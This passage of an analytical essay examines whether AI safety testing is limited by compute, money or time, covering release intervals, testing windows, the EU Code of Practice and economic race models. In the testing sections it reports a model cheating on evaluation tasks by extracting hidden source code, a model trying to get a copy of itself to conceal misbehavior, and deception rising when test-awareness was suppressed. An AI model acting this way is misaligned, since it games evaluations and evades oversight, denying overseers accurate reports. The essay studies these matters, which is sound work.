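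### Safety teams that are poor inside rich companies

A safety team has only the resources its company gives it, so it could be short of chips and skilled people even if the company had $100 billion in the bank. In that case, the older explanation of underfunding would still apply, but to one department rather than the whole organization.

The best-known example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in July 2023. Led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured up to that date, over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to new products. Soon afterward, when OpenAI had already broken up the team, Fortune reported from about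 half a dozen sources that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

The promise would have mattered less over time even if OpenAI had kept it, because it referred to compute secured by mid-2023. If a company reserves 20 of its 100 units of compute, the reserve is 20% of the total. Once the company has 400 units, the same 20 are only 5%.

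Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-led research and development used about 12%, though the two categories may overlap. The 6% figure excludes the chips that serve customers and covers only one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work.

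A safety team with 6% of a developer's compute could have all it needs, because reading through a model's answers takes far less compute than training the model. The share alone therefore doesn't show how much the team would gain from more compute. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated on pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. This suggests that competition has some influence on how the company divides its compute now.

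None of these figures shows how many people work on safety, and people matter because chips and researchers depend on each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

The labor can come from people or from AI agents. If safety research follows roughly the same formula, which is only an assumption, a team that doubled its compute but not its labor would get 37% more done. A team that tripled its labor with AI agents, but had no more chips to run experiments on, would get 83% more done. A developer that gave its safety staff plenty of agents but no more compute would therefore lose much of the benefit. Staff can also come from inside the company, and some researchers did move to safety work in 2026.

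A safety team's shortages of compute and time are partly the same problem. A developer can reassign chips within hours, so if its safety team lacks them, it is usually because managers prefer to use them elsewhere. If managers take chips from capability research, which makes models more powerful, they also slow down the next model, so the safety team gets more time as well as more compute. If they instead take chips that were serving customers, the team gets more compute but the dates of new models don't change.

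*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes using this second effect to slow AI development. In its invented example, pacing cuts the share of a developer's compute used for capability research from 66% to 20%, with 51% then used to serve customers. Most of the chips in such a plan need not go to safety, because taking them away from capability research is enough to gain time.

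*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. In the model, a regulator minimizes the chance of a catastrophe, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how long any capability is delayed. Taking compute from customers does less harm when finishing the new generation of AI would greatly improve what they get, because cutting capability research would postpone that improvement. When finishing it would add little, taking compute from capability research does less harm.

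The results favor the view that compute is what safety teams lack. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 75%, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cut it to 51%. If the chance was 25%, the same change cut it to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also took compute from capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. So in this model, giving a safety team more chips provides most of the available protection without delaying new models.

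That result is a real difficulty for the strong claim that extra money or compute would not help AI developers at all. But it depends on how quickly compute produces safety knowledge in Gan's model. If the work must wait for retraining, human judgment or weeks of observation, extra chips will help less. The regulator's limit on delay may also make the model a poor test of what a long delay could do. And Gan studies research over the whole period in which AI becomes more powerful, while testers preparing one launch have a few weeks. A safety team can turn compute into methods, tools and trained staff over several years, but in the last two weeks before a release it mostly has to use what it already has.

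A company can correct an internal shortage of compute fairly directly by reserving a share for safety and publishing how much of it the safety team used. OpenAI's unkept promise shows why companies should define that share as a percentage of current compute and let outsiders check. A company can't reserve days for safety work in the same way without deciding when to release the model.

### Why padded deadlines can fail

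Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, showed mathematically that adding slack to deadlines does not always preserve quality. This matters because the obvious way to give testers more time is to add an empty week to the schedule. Austin's model describes software developers who care about doing good work but fear that a missed deadline will hurt their careers. A developer who is running late can take a shortcut that the manager will not see.

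INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a summary of an operations research paper, describes a real case in which a team installing software in a new manufacturing plant fell behind. To meet the deadline, the team took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, but only after their own role had become less obvious. The software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

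Padding a deadline makes people less likely to miss it, but it also makes missing it more embarrassing, because almost everybody else is on time. This can backfire, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the embarrassment of missing a deadline, on a scale from 0 to 10, is ten times the share of tasks that people can finish on time without shortcuts. A developer who would otherwise be late takes a shortcut if the embarrassment would exceed 5, which is how much she minds doing poor work. If padding raises the share from below half to above half, developers who would still be late start taking shortcuts.

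- With tight deadlines, people can finish 40 tasks on time. The embarrassment is 4, so nobody takes a shortcut, and the other 60 tasks are late but sound.
- With some padding, people can finish 80 tasks on time. The embarrassment rises to 8, and all 20 of the remaining tasks get a shortcut.
- With a great deal of padding, people can finish 99 tasks on time. The embarrassment is 9.9, but there is only one task left for which anyone needs a shortcut.

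Moderate padding gives the worst result. Austin concluded that managers could eliminate shortcuts by setting deadlines so aggressive that people often miss them and nobody thinks less of those who do. He recommended that managers subtract time from their best estimates to set these deadlines for staff, but add slack to the same estimates for planning.

If a team of AI testers' best estimate is that their work will take 20 days, their target might be day 16, while the company plans to release on day 26. The testers would often miss their target, and nobody would blame them. The ten days between the two dates are schedule margin that belongs to the release as a whole rather than to any one person's task.

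Austin's argument does not justify short testing windows, because tight deadlines work in his model when people can miss them with few consequences, and missing a public launch date has serious ones. OpenAI's early invitations to the GPT-4o launch made the date more embarrassing to miss, which in Austin's model would encourage shortcuts. He also derived his result from assumptions about how people behave and did not test it on real projects. Safety testers may be more willing than ordinary programmers to miss a deadline, particularly if they work for an outside organization and do not depend on the developer for promotion.

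His objection doesn't apply to margin that testers can use without having to excuse themselves. It also helps if the company makes the release depend on the test results, so that a tester who needs four more days is following the plan. In his model, a shortcut is worthwhile only because the manager can't see it, so having a second team repeat a sample of the tests would make shortcuts less attractive. This matters more than usual in safety testing, because a skipped test produces no warning.

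For the margin to count as slack, the people who set the launch date also have to leave it in place. In the example, a manager who learns on day 15 that a rival will release on day 20 can cancel most of the spare days without dismissing any testers or cutting the budget.

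## Release intervals and testing time at AI developers

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new leading model about every eight weeks, compared with about every ten weeks in 2025. People who test these models say their testing time has fallen much more sharply, in some cases from months to days. Release intervals and testing time can change by different amounts because a company that tests several models at once can release often and still test each one for months.

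### How often new models come out

The table lists models that were at or near the top of each company's range when they came out, and leaves out most smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic sells its most powerful recent models under two names. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is the same model with some safeguards lifted for approved customers.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
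| Jan–Mar 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar) |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | o3 (Apr 16) | Claude Opus 4 (May 22) | |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | GPT-5 (Aug 7) | Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29) | |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1 (Nov 12), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov) |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb 5), GPT-5.4 (Mar 5) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb) |
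| Apr–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5 (Apr 23) | Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (Jun 9) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (by June) |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3) | Fable 5.1 (Sep 1) | |
| Oct–Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 18) | Mythos 5.2 (Nov 9) | Gemini 4 (by October) |

Many of the 2026 dates come from the companies' notices to customers, such as Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies OpenAI's notices, gives the date for GPT-6.2 Astra.

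OpenAI released a new leading model every 72 days on average from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.2, and every 57 days from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's average interval fell from 68 days before Opus 4.5 to 58 days after it. The interval shrank by about a fifth at OpenAI and a seventh at Anthropic. Single intervals in 2026 ranged from 12 to 84 days, so some of this change could be chance.

Releases did not steadily speed up either. OpenAI slowed down during 2026, with its first three intervals after GPT-5.2 averaging 44 days and its next three averaging 70. Google released leading models less often than the other two companies. It also tends to offer a preview well before the finished version, so its average interval would depend heavily on which of the two dates is counted.

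Launches are much more frequent when smaller models are included. Counting every main Claude model, Anthropic had 12 launches between November 24, 2025, and October 7, 2026, an average of one every 29 days. Four of them were between September 1 and October 7. Some of these models were cheaper rather than more capable. For example, Anthropic described Opus 5 as coming close to Fable 5 at half the price.

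Suppose one team needs four weeks to test a model. If it tests only leading models, which arrive every 57 or 58 days, it is busy about half the time and can spend the rest investigating odd results or building better tests. If it tests every Claude model, it is busy 97% of the time, and a single result that needs an extra week makes it late for the next model. A developer with money can handle frequent releases by adding a second team, but it can't buy more days between when a particular model is ready and when it launches.

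Outside testers have to follow several companies, whose releases sometimes fall close together. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day that Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and GPT-6 Astra came out two days after Fable 5.1. An organization testing for both companies would have needed twice the staff in those weeks and might have had little for them to do a month later.

### Testing windows from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

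The best-known figures on testing time come from an April 2025 Financial Times report, which City AM retold. The report was based on accounts from eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), testers had six months to review GPT-4 and found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months. For o3, one of OpenAI's first models to reason at length before answering, some testers had less than a week. They also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested a less advanced version than the one it released, or cited an earlier model's results instead of testing the new model. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are."

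If GPT-4's testers had stopped after a week, they would have missed what they found in the third month. Testers of later models, however, might have found the same things sooner because they knew what to look for and had tests ready. OpenAI's models also change in smaller steps than in 2023, so each one may need less investigation.

OpenAI released six leading models in 2026 up to November. If testers got four weeks with each model, they had 24 weeks in total, almost as long as the testers of GPT-4 had. If they got one week with each model, they had six weeks in total and would not have found any problem that takes two months to detect before the model went on sale.

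Tests also become less useful as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer track progress in hacking with its existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly 100% of one set, given 30 attempts at each problem, and 66% of a harder one. When a benchmark stops being useful, testers have to design new problems, as they did for GPT-4. Reusing tests can explain part of the fall in testing time from months to days, but it explains less as more tests need replacing.

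METR has said more than most testers about how long it gets to test models. In 2024 it had about ten days with o1, the predecessor of o3. Many of the model's failures on METR's tests appeared to come from fixable faults in the setup rather than a lack of ability. METR didn't have time to fix all of these faults, so it could not say with confidence how capable the model might be.

The next year, METR said it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time," according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had tested the model only with simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and take many steps) and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety.

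METR first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and reached a usable estimate. METR (2025) reported that the model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes. So testing windows did not shrink at every release, although the testers who spoke to Axios a year later described another drop in testing time.

All these accounts could mislead. The eight people who spoke to the Financial Times and the testers who told Axios about shorter windows were anonymous, so an outsider can't tell whether they worked on similar tests or whether others had plenty of time. People with a complaint are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Testers who publish under their own names may have the opposite bias, because they depend on developers for access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before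 it appeared. METR (2026) said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that drew on non-public information.

Outside testers' time is also only part of the total testing time. OpenAI said in a June 2026 announcement that it had spent multiple weeks trying to break the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testers might have had a few days at the end of that period, or most of it. A developer could make this clear by publishing, for each model, when each group of testers started, how many hours they worked, and which planned tests they did not finish.

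### What testers were short of

A complaint about a short testing window doesn't by itself show that time was the main limit, but a few cases are described in enough detail to check this at least roughly.

In mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people might be able to use the model to create biological weapons. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, some of the company's testers met with outside biosecurity experts and offered to go without sleep and finish testing in 72 hours, so that the release could stay on schedule. Amodei told them that they would not do a good job that way. They took almost a week and found that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late.

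More money would have done little for those testers, who already had the experts and the model. Anthropic was also closing an investment round at the time that valued it at more than $60 billion. The testers needed a few more days, which Amodei could grant on his own. He called the delay "painful" because of the competition, but evidently found it acceptable. The case shows that time can be the main limit on a team's work even when the company's leader can choose to allow more of it. The account comes largely from Amodei, so it probably shows his decision in a favorable light.

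A year later, Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.6 system card that it had evaluated the model under time pressure, and it expected development schedules to remain compressed. It did not give a number of days or report dropping any test. It also promised a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging people's work, and published it on February 10, five days after the launch. Anthropic had prepared that report before the launch, so the delay affected outside readers more than the release decision.

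The team was short of both people and time. Anthropic relied on the model itself to repair the testing software, though more engineers could have done some of that work. Anthropic had also tested several snapshots of the model during training and based its assessment on the highest score any of them reached, so the assessment didn't depend entirely on the last few days. On biological weapons, Anthropic said its staff did not know enough about who might try to build them and what help those people would need, partly because the staff had no access to restricted information. A larger budget or a later launch would not necessarily have solved that problem.

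Opus 4.7 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.6. Before the launch, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review a nearly final draft of the alignment assessment for Opus 4.7. According to the technology site All Things How, the review described the assessment as assembled under time pressure, with questions still open and less evidence from use inside the company than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed. One open question was about deception, which increased more than it had in earlier models when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of knowing that it was being tested. Anthropic thought this needed more work and released the model without fully resolving it.

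This is the clearest case of a time shortage, because Anthropic itself identified worthwhile work that it had not finished when the model went on sale. More researchers might have shortened some of that work, but Anthropic could have gathered more evidence from internal use just by waiting.

METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol had little to do with the calendar. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version of it, and its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR measures capability by the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, and its estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating:

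| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures reliable. It relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. Another week with the same tasks would have produced more cheating. METR needed tasks that are harder to cheat on, which it can write between releases if it has the staff. It also wanted to know whether training was making models better behaved or only better at avoiding detection. According to METR, testers can't find that out in an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's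 internal systems.

Some of the people who spoke to Axios lacked things that money could buy. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a company that tests AI models, and a client had asked him for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. A single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, which a small testing company may not be able to afford but any of the leading developers could.

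Other testers had to share one connection to a model and soon reached its query limit. More days or a higher limit would have helped them, but only the developer could grant either.

The judgments in the next table are rough, since nobody ran these evaluations again with more money or more time.

| Case | Main shortage | Would money have helped? | Would more days have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and o1, 2024 | Time to repair faulty tests | Somewhat | Yes |
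| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Days before the launch | Very little | Yes, and Anthropic allowed them |
| Opus 4.6, 2026 | Staff hours and days | Yes, for the software work | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, 2026 | Time to resolve open questions | Somewhat | Yes |
| METR and GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Tasks resistant to cheating, and internal access | For the tasks, if spent in advance | Not with the same tasks |
| Testers sharing a connection, 2026 | Queries | Not unless the developer raised the limit | Yes |
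| EquiStamp's benchmark, 2026 | Undisclosed software flaws | Yes | Very little |

More days of testing would have helped in five of the seven cases. This supports the weak version of the claim about AI developers better than the strong one, in which extra money would achieve nothing. Money spent months earlier on better tasks or more staff could have made several of the short testing periods more useful.

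Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give outside testers access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side." He attributed short testing windows, limited access, and expensive benchmarks to this. If he is right, an outside tester with a bigger budget would still have to accept whatever window the developer offers. His explanation applies less well to Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, where the developer's own staff were short of time.

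### Models already in use before their release

Measuring testing time up to the public launch can be misleading if the company's own staff have already been using the model for weeks. Suppose a developer finishes a model on day 0, lets its staff use it from day 5, and releases it on day 33. Outside testers who start on day 5 have four weeks before the release, but none before the first wide use. If the model can do damage inside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, testing during those four weeks comes too late for that danger.

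Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies in April 2026 but decided not to release it to the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. If its testing window were measured up to public release, the window would have no end date, even though many people were using the model.

OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol also produced incidents, which the company shared with METR. In some, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught them, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. The monitoring took place while staff were using the model, so it could detect harm but not always prevent it.

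OpenAI moved part of its testing of GPT-6 Astra to an earlier stage. According to the model's system card, it must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally, and OpenAI then monitors everything it does during internal use. The model had reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls Critical, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development for a model at that level, regardless of the company's release plans.

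Delaying all internal use until every test is finished would also have a downside for safety, because testers learn from that use. Anthropic considered the lack of evidence from internal use a weakness of its assessment of Opus 4.7. Running a short test before internal use and a longer one before release partly avoids this problem. But the company then has two testing periods to protect, and a delay in the first holds up its own researchers as well as its customers.

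A company that runs a model on its own computers can suspend access to it after launch. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after launching it, and restored it on July 1. Testing that continues after a launch can therefore still reduce harm, though it can't undo harm that has already happened. If a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can't withdraw the copies that others have downloaded.

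### Rules on testing time

The most specific public standard for testing time comes from the European Union. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to fulfill them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code, commits signatories to giving testers enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them, and analyze the results. The chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

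The Code's standard of 20 business days is four weeks if there are no holidays. METR had exactly that long to test GPT-5 and shared its preliminary results after 16 of the 20 days. Some testers had less than a week for o3, far below the standard, but o3 came out before the Code existed.

Under the Code, companies promise adequate compute, staff, engineering support and access to the model, including a version with few or no safeguards, in addition to testing time. A developer that gave testers 20 days but set a low limit on queries would therefore still fall short of the Code. An industry submission on an earlier draft objected that such expectations for outside testers went far beyond existing practice.

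The promise has several gaps:

- The 20 days are only an example, so a company can argue that a particular test needs fewer.
- They cover the testing itself. If the results are bad, the company has to add safeguards and assess the risks again, but the Code suggests no number of days for that second round.
- A company can do without outside testers if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one that it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. This could spare Anthropic much of the work on its cheaper models.

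The Code mentions, as an example of an early search, a public call for testers that stays open for 20 business days. A company that made such a call and then gave the testers another 20 business days would need eight weeks, about the average interval between leading models in 2026. It could avoid most of the delay by hiring testers well before the model was ready or by keeping the same testers from one model to the next.

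Under the Code, companies also promise to run lighter tests before release, at set points in a model's development. They can define these points by, for example, the amount of compute used in training or who has access to the model. The lighter tests do not have to meet the 20-day standard.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU AI Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information from developers, test their models itself, and order recalls. Companies can comply with the Act without following the Code, so a window shorter than the Code's doesn't automatically break the law.

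Most developers' own policies are less specific about time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 of them and found that nine set out when or how often the company tests its models, such as during training and before release. A company could follow such a schedule and still give its testers only three days each time. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide how long to test.

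The framework that President Trump set up in June 2026 limits the government's vetting to 30 days, whereas the European Code suggests a minimum period for testing. A developer could satisfy both by giving outside testers and the government access four weeks before the launch.

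## How rivals' speed makes time scarce

A developer that spends another month on tests gives its rivals a month to catch up or get ahead. Fear of losing that month is the usual explanation for short testing windows. Economic models show how this fear can make companies hurry even when all of them would prefer to go slower. Its effect in practice is harder to establish, because investors, customers and the companies' own ambitions also push them to hurry.

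### The basic race argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) puts the argument in a simple mathematical form. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

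A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams all choose the same safety level s without knowing any team's capability, and one of them considers cutting its safety level by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ.
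- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the chance of disaster is now higher by ε. The team loses ε/n.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams take every precaution.

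The formula doesn't include money. A team with an unlimited budget would still cut its precautions, because they make it fall behind in the race. The argument therefore applies to rich companies at least as well as to poor ones.

Knowing more about rivals can make disaster more likely. If both teams in the example know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the stronger team cuts its precautions whenever the other is close behind. But the teams in this model choose only once, while real companies can respond to each other over months, during which their safety researchers can learn something.

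### A race in which waiting helps

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion to the study of safety compute, adds both time and learning. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The model has five parts:

1. **Compute.** Each developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Total compute doubles every six months.
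2. **Capability.** At full speed the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Research has diminishing returns, so a developer that halves its research share, from 50% to 25%, finishes only about four months later.
3. **Safety knowledge.** A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute and simply takes time. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share.
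4. **Hazard.** The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs. Some of it comes from having a powerful model in use, and the rest from each step up to a stronger model. Adding up the monthly rates gives the cumulative hazard H, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the chance is 75%.
5. **The contest.** Developers compete for a commercial prize, and each month of lead improves a developer's chances. A lead of one year multiplies its odds against any one rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them hoped to earn.

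In this model, a developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at each level, exposed to the danger of the models it already has. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V. It is the amount by which the cumulative hazard, H, falls when development takes one month longer, and it works much like a shadow price of time. If V is 2% a month, one more month lowers H by 0.02.

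### The hurdle for one more month

Suppose that N developers are level with each other and one of them considers finishing a month later.

- **Less danger.** The developer is only one of N sources of hazard, so its delay lowers the total by V/N.
- **Later earnings.** It loses r, the monthly discount rate, because money is worth less to it the later it comes.
- **Worse odds.** Its chance of the prize falls. Measured against everything the developer expects to earn, the loss is κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ is the contest's sensitivity to a month's lead, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

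The developer accepts the delay only if the benefit at least equals the two losses:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle that V must reach:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule that delays everyone by the same month changes the calculation. It lowers the hazard from all N sources, so the industry counts the whole of V. Nobody's odds of the prize change, which leaves only the later earnings to set against it:

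V ≥ r

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. The hurdle is then 0.25% a month under a common rule and 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, for a racing developer, which is 33 times as high. If another month of safety work would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.02, it would clear the first hurdle but not the second, so the three developers would gain from a rule that made them all wait, but none would wait alone.

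The hurdles lead to very different outcomes:

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
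| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule almost stops capability research, and the work still gets done because total compute keeps doubling. If only one of the three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, about a quarter as far as it falls under the common rule.

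### More safety compute without more time

Gan tests whether a rich developer could avoid the delay by spending more on safety, raising every developer's safety share from 5% of compute to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, which helps but leaves most of the danger in place.

This is partly because developers respond by racing faster. With better safeguards, arriving a month sooner adds less danger, so they raise capability research from 50% of compute to 75%. Under Gan's formula for arrival dates, this shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to just under 16. Interpolating between Gan's other results suggests that the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to roughly 46% if developers had kept capability research at 50%. The faster race therefore cancels about a quarter of the possible reduction in risk.

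The rest of the shortfall comes from the way safety knowledge builds up. Five times the compute speeds up learning by only 62%, because half the learning takes time whatever the developer spends and the other half has diminishing returns. Multiplying the rate of learning by the number of months gives the stock of safety knowledge at the end:

| Situation | Months of learning | Safety knowledge at the end | Chance of catastrophe |
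|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, 5% of compute for safety | 18 | 1.6 | 75% |
| Racing, 25% for safety | 16 | 2.2 | 53.6% |
| Common rule, 5% for safety | 69 | 5.9 | 6% |

A common rule limited to 12 months of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47% without any increase in the safety share. In this calibration, giving everyone an extra year helps slightly more than quintupling everyone's safety share. Both help, which fits the weak version of the claim about AI developers. Gan's companion study was more favorable to safety compute, but it ruled out long delays.

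### What drives Gan's numbers

The calibration is illustrative. Gan doesn't estimate any company's actual risk, and several assumptions strongly affect the results:

- **The scenario.** The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are judgments rather than measurements.
- **The speed of the race.** Gan assumes that racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research, then chooses κ so that they do. The 8.3% hurdle is therefore no evidence that competition is strong. If impatient investors or ambitious founders were the real reason for the speed, this method would still attribute it to the contest.
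- **The level of danger.** If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. Below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed speed, because impatience and disregard for others' losses already push developers beyond it.
- **Learning that takes time.** If safety knowledge did not grow with time, a longer takeoff would only mean longer exposure to danger. Developers would then have no reason to slow down, with or without a common rule.
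- **Fixed plans.** Each developer picks one research share and keeps it. It can't speed up when a rival gets ahead or slow down when the rival does.
- **Worthless customers.** Revenue from customers during the takeoff period does not count toward a developer's payoff. With 25% of compute for safety and 75% for capability research, racing developers stop serving customers altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to pay for their compute, could hardly do that.

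The inequality is more reliable than the numbers. As long as a delay reduces a company's chance of leading and part of the danger falls on others, the company will require a larger benefit from a month of testing than the industry as a whole would.

### When rivals choose to wait

Companies that can respond to each other may do better than those Gan describes. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

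The firms race if the risk is low enough. At high enough risk, racing is no longer stable, and pacing can hold without government involvement. The leader stops at a certain distance above the threshold and waits until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible. Two companies could then race only because each expects the other to, and credible news that one was slowing could change what the other did.

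In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps level with the threshold gives up less growth. In Gan's model, more productive safety research makes developers race faster, although the risk still falls. Both models also treat information differently from *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing more about rivals raises the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, since a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Openness probably helps companies that can still change course and harms those about to make a single final choice.

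*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the choice between launching an AI now and testing it first. Each of two firms can launch in the first of two periods, or test its AI and launch in the second if the test finds nothing wrong. If only one firm launches early and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other launches.

An invented example shows how much depends on that advantage. Suppose two firms are each developing a model. A safe model earns $1 billion in each period if it has no competitor, and an unsafe one costs its developer $2.5 billion in damages. Each model has a 30% chance of being unsafe, and there is a 60% chance that both are safe. A test would find any fault. A firm that launches alone without testing loses $50 million on average in the first period (0.7 × $1 billion − 0.3 × $2.5 billion). If both launch without testing,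 they share the market and lose an average of $25 million each. Together they would earn more by testing first.

- If the first to launch keeps 60% of the market, launching early gains a firm about $60 million in the second period (0.6 × 10% of $1 billion). That exceeds the $50 million loss, so both launch without testing.
- If it keeps 55%, the gain is about $30 million. A firm would not launch alone, but it would launch if it expected its rival to, because the loss would then be only $25 million.
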